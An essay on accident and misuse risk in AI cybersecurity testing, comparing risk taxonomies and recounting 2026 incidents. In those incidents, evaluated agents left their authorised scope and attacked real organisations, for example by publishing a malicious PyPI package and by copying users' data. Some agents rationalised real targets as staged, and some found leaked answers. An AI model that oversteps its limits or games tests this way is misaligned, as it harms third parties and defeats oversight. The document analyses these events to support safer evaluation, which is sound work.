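# Accident Risk and Misuse Risk in AI Security Testing

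## How AI security tests work and who takes part

AI security testing measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Companies that build large models test them before release, as do firms they hire, government institutes and independent researchers. Most of these testers want to prevent harm, but the skill they measure is one a thief would want, and they can only measure it by letting a model use it.

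AI security testing creates two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the chance that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Accident risk is the chance of harm that no responsible person intended, for example when a test reaches a stranger's computers. In 2026, several evaluators (those who run tests of AI models) reported incidents of this kind. Anyone who writes rules for this work has to ask whether they can judge how likely harm is from who acts and why.

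### Why developers measure hacking ability

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it needs to know a model's abilities in detail to design suitable safeguards. One common safeguard is the misuse classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs in a publicly available model. A model that can take over an office network by itself needs much more filtering than one that can barely follow a hacking tutorial. Anthropic began testing its models' cybersecurity abilities in February 2025 with 40 challenges from a public collection called Cybench, and has added others as its models improved.

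OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help malicious actors steal credentials and speed up their attacks. A high score is therefore not necessarily bad, and the developer can use it to judge how much will depend on who gets to use the model.

### From task prompt to score

A capture-the-flag challenge is a test in which the attacker must break into a system and retrieve a planted piece of data, the "flag". For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a new model can break into a small company's network. Engineers build a network for a fictional furniture maker out of three virtual machines: a public website, a staff file server and an accounts server. They save a short random string on the accounts server as the flag, and leave weaknesses along the way that a skilled attacker could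 find. Human hackers also compete in these challenges, and Cybench's tasks come from their competitions.

The three machines are in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. They are also the test's scope, meaning the systems and actions the organisers have authorised.

The next step is the task prompt. For the furniture maker, it might tell the model that it is playing an outside attacker, give the website's address, describe what a flag looks like and ask for the flag. Such prompts often leave the method open because choosing one is part of the skill being tested. They should also set limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organisations tell the model clearly what its task covers and what restrictions apply.

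A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to tools, typically a command line and a way to run small programs. This makes it an agent, an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe this as a feedback loop. The agent issues a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the agent uses that output to choose its next command. At the furniture maker, the agent might study the website, find a way into the file server and work from there towards the accounts. The run ends when the agent submits the right string, gives up or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

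A program then compares the submitted string with the real flag and records a pass or a fail. A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which government institutes gave two models ten attempts at each task, with a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens. One model had mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

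Suppose the agent finds the furniture maker's flag in four runs out of ten, a success rate of 40 per cent. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten further runs is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

Evaluators also have to check the transcripts, because an agent can submit the correct flag without breaking in. CAISI discovered that someone had left the solution to one Cybench task in a configuration file, where agents found it. If the engineers who built the furniture maker test made the same mistake, the agent would pass without hacking anything.

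A single challenge tests a few skills in isolation. To test whether a model can combine many skills, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that by May a later version of the model had succeeded in six of ten.

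Those results are strong, but the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network. Written tests support an even narrower conclusion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) separates practical exploitation tests from question-and-answer tests, which measure how much a model knows about security but not what it can do with that knowledge.

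### Two choices that make a test both informative and dangerous

The first choice is to switch off the misuse classifiers. With them on, the furniture-maker test would stall at the first blocked command, and the evaluator would learn little about the underlying model. Attackers look for ways around filters, so it matters what the model can do without them. Developers let AISI disable the classifiers as a trusted partner, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the purpose is to measure the most a model can do. Disabling the classifiers does not remove a model's safety training, which shapes its behaviour from within. Anthropic kept that training in the models whose incidents it described, though for other tests it sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions that lack it.

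The second choice is to allow internet access. Anthropic runs most of its cyber evaluations offline. But real attackers rely on the internet, and Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some scenarios lose realism without it. AISI allowed access so agents could download the tools they needed.

Internet access meant to improve a measurement can also make it invalid. CAISI found four cases in which an OpenAI model solved a Cybench challenge by looking up a published answer, three with GPT-5 and one with o3. The furniture maker's challenge has no published answer because the company is invented, but a real furniture maker may have a similar name and a website.

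An evaluator who turns off the classifiers but keeps the sandbox closed still has one barrier, because the agent can damage only a simulated company, provided the sandbox holds. If the internet is open but the classifiers are on, they should stop most attacks before they reach anyone. An evaluator who both turns off the classifiers and opens the internet has only the prompt, the model's training and any monitoring to protect third parties, the people and organisations outside the test that have not agreed to take part. Australia's cyber security agency cautions in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had the classifiers off and the internet open when its agents acted against real people in July 2026. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating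 dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

### Testing a model and testing with a model

All of these tests evaluate a model. A company can also use a model to test its own defences, and the two activities are easy to confuse because the model may run the same commands in both.

A real furniture maker might point an AI tool at its own network to find flaws it can repair. The evaluator with the pretend furniture maker wants to learn about the model instead, and discards the network after the test. The evaluator's agent should not be able to touch anything real, whereas the company's tool touches real systems by design, which is acceptable because the owner has given permission. That permission covers only the company's own property, so it does not extend to a linked server owned by a supplier who has not agreed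 to the test. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests for both capability assessment and use in cyber defence, but not the security of live systems where agents already operate.

### The actors

The table gives the usual case for each actor; individual organisations vary.

| Actor | Usual aim | Access | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Learn what a model can do and choose safeguards | Unreleased models, with classifiers off if it wishes | Its own policies, legal liability, reputation, outside reviewers |
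| Contracted evaluator | Give developers an outside assessment | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Contract, reputation, the client's checks |
| Government institute | Inform the state and warn developers | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes with classifiers off | Internal security rules, public accountability, the developer's consent |
| Independent researcher | Publish measurements and expose weaknesses | Mostly public models, and models anyone can download | Classifiers, terms of use, ethics review, computer-crime law |
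| Company using AI testing tools | Find flaws in its own systems | Public or specially approved models, plus passwords to its own network | The agreed scope, contracts, data-protection law |
| Careless user | Finish an ordinary task | Public models, plus whatever accounts the user connects | Classifiers, employer's rules, liability for damage |
| Criminal | Money | Public models, stolen accounts, downloadable models without filters | Classifiers, account bans, police |
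| State | Spying, sabotage or defence | All of the above, plus its own models and specialists | Fear of retaliation, diplomacy, domestic law |

The actors with the best intentions tend to have the most access to a model. A developer or a government institute can ask for a version without the filters that a criminal usually faces.

Outside testing firms also work under time pressure. Irregular typically has roughly 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for each planned release, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison. Developers hire such firms because, according to Anthropic, outside partners supply more varied environments than it could build alone and offer an independent view. Hiring them also splits responsibility for a single test between the developer and the firm.

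Government institutes differ greatly in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million and CAISI's budget for the year at about $10 million, and lists similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The US government's tests of hacking ability are voluntary for developers. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that officials had settled the details, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House did not publish the framework at that time. Independent researchers generally make their work public. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a public set of cyber ranges on which its makers tested six leading AI systems.

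Any row of the table can include careless actors, who are people or organisations that intend no harm but take less care than the danger calls for. A government institute can be careless, though an office worker is the more familiar example. In one kind of task in the trial by Seah and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post some messages from a file, and one of the messages contains a password. The request is innocent, so a filter that looks for malice would not flag it.

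### Hazard and harm, motive and competence

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, and harm is the damage itself. If the furniture maker's sandbox has an unnoticed connection to the internet, that connection is a hazard as soon as the engineers set it up. Harm occurs when an agent uses it to copy a real shop's customer records. Hundreds of runs may pass in between without trouble. NIST, NSA and CISA account for this gap between hazard and harm by defining a "near-miss", an event that stops short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Evaluators who count only harms will conclude that the sandbox is safe until an agent causes harm. A test score also describes a hazard, because it measures what a model could do to a certain kind of network but not whether anybody will direct the model at such a network.

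Motive is what an actor wants to happen, and competence is how reliably the actor can make it happen without causing something else. The evaluator who overlooked the connection has a good motive and, on this occasion, poor competence. A would-be thief who cannot get a useful answer from a filtered model has a bad motive and poor competence, and probably hurts nobody. Attacking and containing an attack are separate skills, and an AI model can make a beginner much more competent at attacking without improving their ability to contain the attack.

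The number of runs also matters. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator's set-up gives each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a real company. Over 5,000 independent runs, the chance of reaching one at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The evaluator's good intentions affect that figure only if they change the chance per run or the number of runs. They may do so, because people who want to avoid harm have a reason to check the sandbox beforehand and to stop when something looks wrong. They also have a reason to warn whoever was hit, while a criminal has a reason to try again. It is unclear how far these habits make up for wider access, weaker filters and thousands of runs.

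## How governance documents separate accident from misuse

An evaluator's agent could damage a stranger's server with the same commands a thief's agent would use. Most AI policy writers would still classify the two events differently because they sort risks by intent. This practice goes back to two publications from the 2010s, one about accidents and one about attacks. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked on both.

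### From accidents and attacks to structural risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems built for real use. It focuses on practical engineering faults, whereas much public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligence. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward takes no account of the vase. Designers make the same mistake if they reward a security-testing agent only for finding a flag when someone else's server stands in its way.

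The paper defines accidents in two more ways. In the introduction, accidents happen when people "specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process", or make other machine-learning errors. A later, broader definition covers cases in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". An unnoticed internet connection in a sandbox is a networking mistake, so it fits only the broader definition. Both definitions treat the designer as the actor, and the first counts carelessness as a cause of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the paper's problems with real cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks miss.

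*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt with attacks, and defined malicious use "loosely" to include all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Its examples included criminals who train machines to hack, armed groups with cheap drones and governments that use AI for repression. The paper left unintended harm to the AI safety literature. It also set aside harm that arises between actors who don't intend any, such as rival developers who neglect safety as they race each other, though it described these threats as "real, important, and urgent".

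That barely accounted for a developer who means no harm but knows of a danger and goes ahead because a competitor would. The meaning of "misuse" was also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues described algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, so readers at the time could not assume that the word implied malice.

By 2019 the two categories had become a standard way to divide AI risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse risks as "the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner", with malice as the clearest case, and accident risks as "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways". They objected that both categories draw attention to "the last step in a causal chain", which is the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from incentives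 and competition rather than from one person's act or one system's failure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risk by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a criminal loses access to a model, or an engineer becomes more careful, the danger may fall a good deal, so it makes sense to focus on that person. But sometimes the danger would stay much the same, because somebody else in the same position would do the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the snow.

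The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a simple accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Release dates put testing firms such as Irregular under similar pressure, although a tight deadline does not prove that anyone cut corners.

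*Thinking About Risks From AI* left open whether structural risk is a third category or a way of looking at accident and misuse risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, treats it mainly as a perspective. On that view, the Uber crash can be an accident with structural causes, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would have reduced a particular risk.

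### Accident and misuse in current documents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, defines malicious use slightly more broadly, to include use for criminal purposes. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* places cyberattacks under malicious use and possible loss of control under malfunctions.

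Systemic risks are broad effects on society, for example on jobs. Structural risk instead concerns the causes of harm, so a single leaked database can have a structural cause even though it is not a systemic harm.

These categories attribute harm either to a person who intends it or to a machine that fails. If an evaluator connects a well-behaved agent to the wrong network, the event does not clearly fit either category, because the agent has not failed in the ordinary sense and nobody meant to hurt anyone. The event is a malfunction only if the network and the people who built it count as part of the system.

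The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies that supply large models, groups risks by type of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists its four systemic risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code does not define these categories by motive, although some of them suggest one. Chin also notes that the code uses "risk modelling" to mean tracing how harm could occur. The more familiar term, "threat modelling", implies an attacker, which some AI risks don't involve.

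In his own scheme, Chin makes intent one of seven properties of a risk. Another is competency, which separates harm done by a model that fails at something people want from harm done by a model that succeeds at something they do not want. In a hacking test, an accident may happen because the agent is very good at breaking in but has the wrong target, and more capable models would then make such accidents worse. The word "accident" usually suggests failure instead, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. A third property, reach, is whether the harm stays with the people involved or spills over to third parties.

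The US standards agency NIST covers deliberate harm in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidance is written mainly for developers and aims to stop people from using models to do harm, so evaluators need other advice on sandbox design. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to society and to large systems, so its categories can also each include both accidents and misuse.

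*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes separating the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". The paper objects to looser usage, such as in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counted preventing malicious use as part of safety.

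Lin and colleagues separate accident from misuse for a technical reason. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, Bob's own calculation will normally give a different number. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Eve may do the same damage to the message as noise, but unlike noise she adapts to the defence, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

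An AI agent that looks for a way out of its sandbox weakens the analogy. Lin and colleagues would treat this as a safety problem because nobody is attacking, but the agent may try one route after another, much as Eve would. An evaluator might therefore need security methods for what they define as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues accept that the fields overlap, and they use the word "misuse" in both. They count a patient relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice as misuse in the safety sense, and an attacker tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as misuse in the security sense.

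### How often documents describe a risk as intentional

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected schemes like these into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They searched academic databases and preprint servers, followed citations and asked experts, and found 17,288 unique records. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from reviewers' choices to estimate when further screening was unlikely to find much. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They added another 31 from later recommendations, up to December 2025. Together, the 74 documents contain 1,725 risks.

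The team classified each risk by three causal factors. Entity is whoever or whatever causes the risk. Intent is whether the risk comes from an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after a model's deployment. Each factor has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way, and the table gives the shares.

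| Factor | Options and shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Slattery and colleagues counted entries in documents and did not record likelihood or severity, so the equal shares for intent do not show that accidents and attacks are equally likely. A document that lists twelve kinds of attack adds twelve intentional risks even if none of them ever happens. The researchers also did not have two people code every entry independently, and they have not tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way. The figures are better evidence of what writers on AI risk think about than of how often accidents and attacks happen. For nearly a third of the coded risks, those writers did not make clear whether anybody intended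 the outcome.

The definition of intent also depends on what somebody expected, even if they did not want it. If a manager expects a test to reach outsiders, regrets this and runs the test anyway, the result would be classed as "intentional". Under most of the other schemes, it would be an accident, or at least unintended.

Much AI security testing happens before a model's release, but only 13 per cent of the coded risks belong to that stage. Slattery and colleagues caution that too much attention to later risks may hide dangers that arise during development.

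### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that both words misrepresent how an AI catastrophe would come about. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, which excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases did. "Misuse" suggests evil intent, but Krueger thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal benefit. He expects weak regulation to normally result in negligent and reckless use of AI, and thinks most of the risk of catastrophe is structural, like that of climate change.

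Several readers denied that the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. Shah thinks "structural" sounds like an excuse instead, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. John Wentworth said that "accident" makes him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in heavy industry. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US president's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame.

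Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about blame, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that discourage care. This part of the objection seems to me to hold whichever word is used, because it concerns what to do next. If a release deadline makes every testing firm skip the same check, urging them to be careful will not achieve much.

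Byrnes defended the distinction for a different reason. Newcomers tend to assume that a villain must be behind an AI catastrophe, so it helps to have a word for disasters that the people who switched on the system did not want. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and asked Rob Bensinger, who had also defended the distinction, what it means to intend a result. Much of the dispute depends on whether it means seeking the result or merely being able to predict it. Seb Farquhar suggested that the negligent but unintended events Krueger had in mind lie between accident and misuse.

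Evan Murphy proposed calling such cases recklessness or gross negligence. Bensinger thought this would backfire, because researchers who do not feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else. Bensinger also argued that a would-be dictator losing control of an AI system should count as an accident, since the person's intent hardly matters once the system is out of control. This classification is reasonable for choosing technical defences but would be odd for deciding whom to punish.

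Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed with him on this point. For example, if two countries fight a war with AI systems and the crossfire kills everyone, the systems may have done what their makers asked, and neither country need have acted maliciously.

Some schemes include a category for carelessness. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and Russell, classifies large-scale harms by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were deliberate. Its six types are diffusion of responsibility, impacts bigger than expected, impacts worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. Wilful indifference covers creators who are unconcerned about the moral consequences of their technology. In one fictional example that resembles a testing accident, researchers generate hate speech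 to build a filter against it, and the collection leaks onto the internet.

Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports from the meeting that debate about openly available models concentrates on people with bad intentions, and often overlooks casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and "the actions of well-intentioned developers". The paper classes harm as intentional or unintentional. Inappropriate deployment, such as a company putting an immature system into service without finding out its limits, is classed as unintentional harm for which the builder and the user share responsibility.

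François and colleagues add that these neglected sources account for many of today's most pressing AI risks. They support this with a study of gaps in the evaluation of social and ethical risks, but that study does not measure how much harm well-meaning developers cause. They had in mind developers who build products on open models, whose position differs from that of an evaluator with an unreleased model.

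### Four testing cases

Suppose that the evaluator with the invented furniture maker runs into trouble four times, and each time a real shop suffers.

- **Open connection:** Engineers overlook a link between the sandbox and the internet. The agent mistakes a real shop for the invented one and copies its customer records.
- **Overstepping agent:** The prompt limits the agent to three machines. It recognises that the shop's server is not one of them and enters it anyway, because the server might help it find the flag.
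- **Ignored warning:** An engineer warns that nobody has checked the sandbox. The manager starts the test to meet a release date, and the agent copies the shop's records.
- **Thief on the staff:** An employee uses the test agent to steal the shop's records for sale. The agent wipes the server by mistake before the employee receives anything.

The table applies the definitions to these cases. *TASRA* is about harm to whole societies, so its row shows how similar events would be classified if they happened on a much larger scale.

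| Scheme | Open connection | Overstepping agent | Ignored warning | Thief on the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident, on the broad description | Accident | Accident, if the result was unexpected | Theft outside the scheme |
| Brundage and colleagues | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | Malicious use |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident | Accident with a structural cause | Misuse |
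| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, if the network is part of the system | Malfunction | Malfunction, if the network is part of the system | Malicious use |
| EU code, in Chin's list | Cyber offence, if anything | Loss of control or cyber offence | Cyber offence, if anything | Cyber offence |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional | Arguably intentional, by the AI | Depends on what the manager expected | Intentional theft |
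| *TASRA* | Bigger than expected | Worse than expected | Wilful indifference | Criminal weaponisation |
| François and colleagues | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Intentional |

The schemes come closest to agreeing about the thief, and NIST's misuse guidance would cover that case too. The wiped server is harder to classify. The employee wanted to copy the records, not destroy them, so Bensinger might call that part an accident. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries that AI security must address, but their formal definition concerns attacks on an AI system. This employee instead used an AI system, which works for anyone who has the password, to attack a shop.

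How to classify the overstepping agent's break-in depends on whether an AI system can have intentions. Slattery and colleagues allow an AI to be the cause of an intentional risk, so they could code the break-in as an expected result of the agent's pursuit of its goal. The other schemes that cover the case consider only the intentions of the people involved, who did not want a break-in. Real events can be as hard to classify. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attributes one breach during an OpenAI evaluation to neglected basic security, but also raises the more serious possibility that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own.

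The schemes differ most on the ignored warning. Brundage and colleagues leave it out, Lin and colleagues treat it like any other unintended harm, and Critch and Russell have a separate type for it. The law has finer grades of fault for a manager who ignores a warning. The choice of category also affects the remedy. Chin's measures against intentional harm include identity checks on customers, which would not stop a manager whom the developer already trusts. Chin suggests better accountability and analysis of what failed for unintentional harm. An analysis of the open connection would probably lead to a better check of the sandbox. The engineer whose warning was ignored had already asked for that check, and needed the authority to delay the test.

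## Accidents caused by wrongly configured tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed accidents in which engineers thought a hacking test had no route to the internet, but it did, and an agent broke into the systems of an organisation outside the test. Irregular had built the environments for all of these tests. The agents used a connection that was already open, unlike the OpenAI models that escaped a closed sandbox and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

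### How Anthropic found its incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own hacking tests for runs in which a model had reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It grouped them into three incidents because four of the six involved the same company.

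The earliest of the six runs took place in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January, that the review had also missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The total is now seven runs.

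In all seven cases, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, which Anthropic believed was true. The engineers' mistake thus became part of the agent's instructions and affected how it interpreted what it found. Evaluators deliberately put realistic details into cyber ranges, so an agent cannot tell from a convincing login page alone that it has left the test. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly stated the scope.

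The same mistake may explain why nobody was watching closely, since people who are sure that a network is closed have little reason to check whether an agent has left it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

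### What the agents did

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a certain user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with almost the same name. In July, Anthropic reported that, across the four runs, the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. The September assessment reports more serious harm. In the run it describes, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when it lost access. It also found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

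Claude Mythos 5 read a document in its simulated environment that described software the fictional company's staff would install. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model published a malicious package there under that name and waited for the fictional staff to install it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

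Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. This was fortunate, because anyone could have installed the package. Opus 4.7 targeted a specific victim, although the wrong one, whereas Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it published the package.

An unreleased internal research model at Anthropic was partway through its task when the test environment shut down the target machine, as it was set to do after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines on the internet, and used well-known techniques to get into one company's application. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

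The fourth incident also began with a broken test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target offline and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. It ran until it had used up its tokens.

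At least two of the four tests had therefore become impossible before the agent attacked outsiders. An agent that cannot finish or quit will keep trying things, and an open connection gives it far more options.

### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

These models write out their reasoning between actions, so Anthropic could compare what each one wrote when the evidence began to point to the real internet.

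Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real system, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

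The research model spent much longer on whether it was on the real internet. It ran tests, concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet, and carried on attacking. Later it saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted, which it called "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". It also cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them had only one affected run each. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7, but its behaviour worried Anthropic most by September.

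Later tests weakened the hopeful reading. Anthropic restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5 per cent of these reruns, so the original stop was probably lucky. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance would rise to about 43 per cent over a hundred actions. But a model that has justified one step may justify the next in the same way, and never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

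### The OpenAI and Meta disclosures

OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 4 August, six days after Irregular told it of an incident. Its models, too, had been given a prompt that ruled out internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for running it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI distinguished this case from an incident at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

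Meta disclosed less. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". Meta also said in a statement carried by Shepparton News that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service, much as in the earlier cases. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems.

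Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter requesting the model's full instructions and a timeline, and asking whether anyone at Meta had monitored the test live. The answers would help to show how closely Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. The letter also described the model as having "departed an environment intended to be isolated", which makes it sound like a breakout. Irregular disagreed, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, and said that the case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. The difference affects the remedy, because strengthening the sandbox does little good if the test is wrongly configured to allow access outside it.

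### Irregular's account and the dispute over "one underlying issue"

Irregular published its own account later in August, focusing on the shared name. It had designed the scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular typically checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company or website, but its initial review missed a little-known domain, which it attributed to "human oversight". The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the models kept to those addresses. In a handful, they also targeted the real domain.

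Irregular reported fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It argued that such incidents are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the agent is supposed to make. It did not blame the missed name on its 48-to-72-hour turnarounds, and no one has published evidence that haste was the cause.

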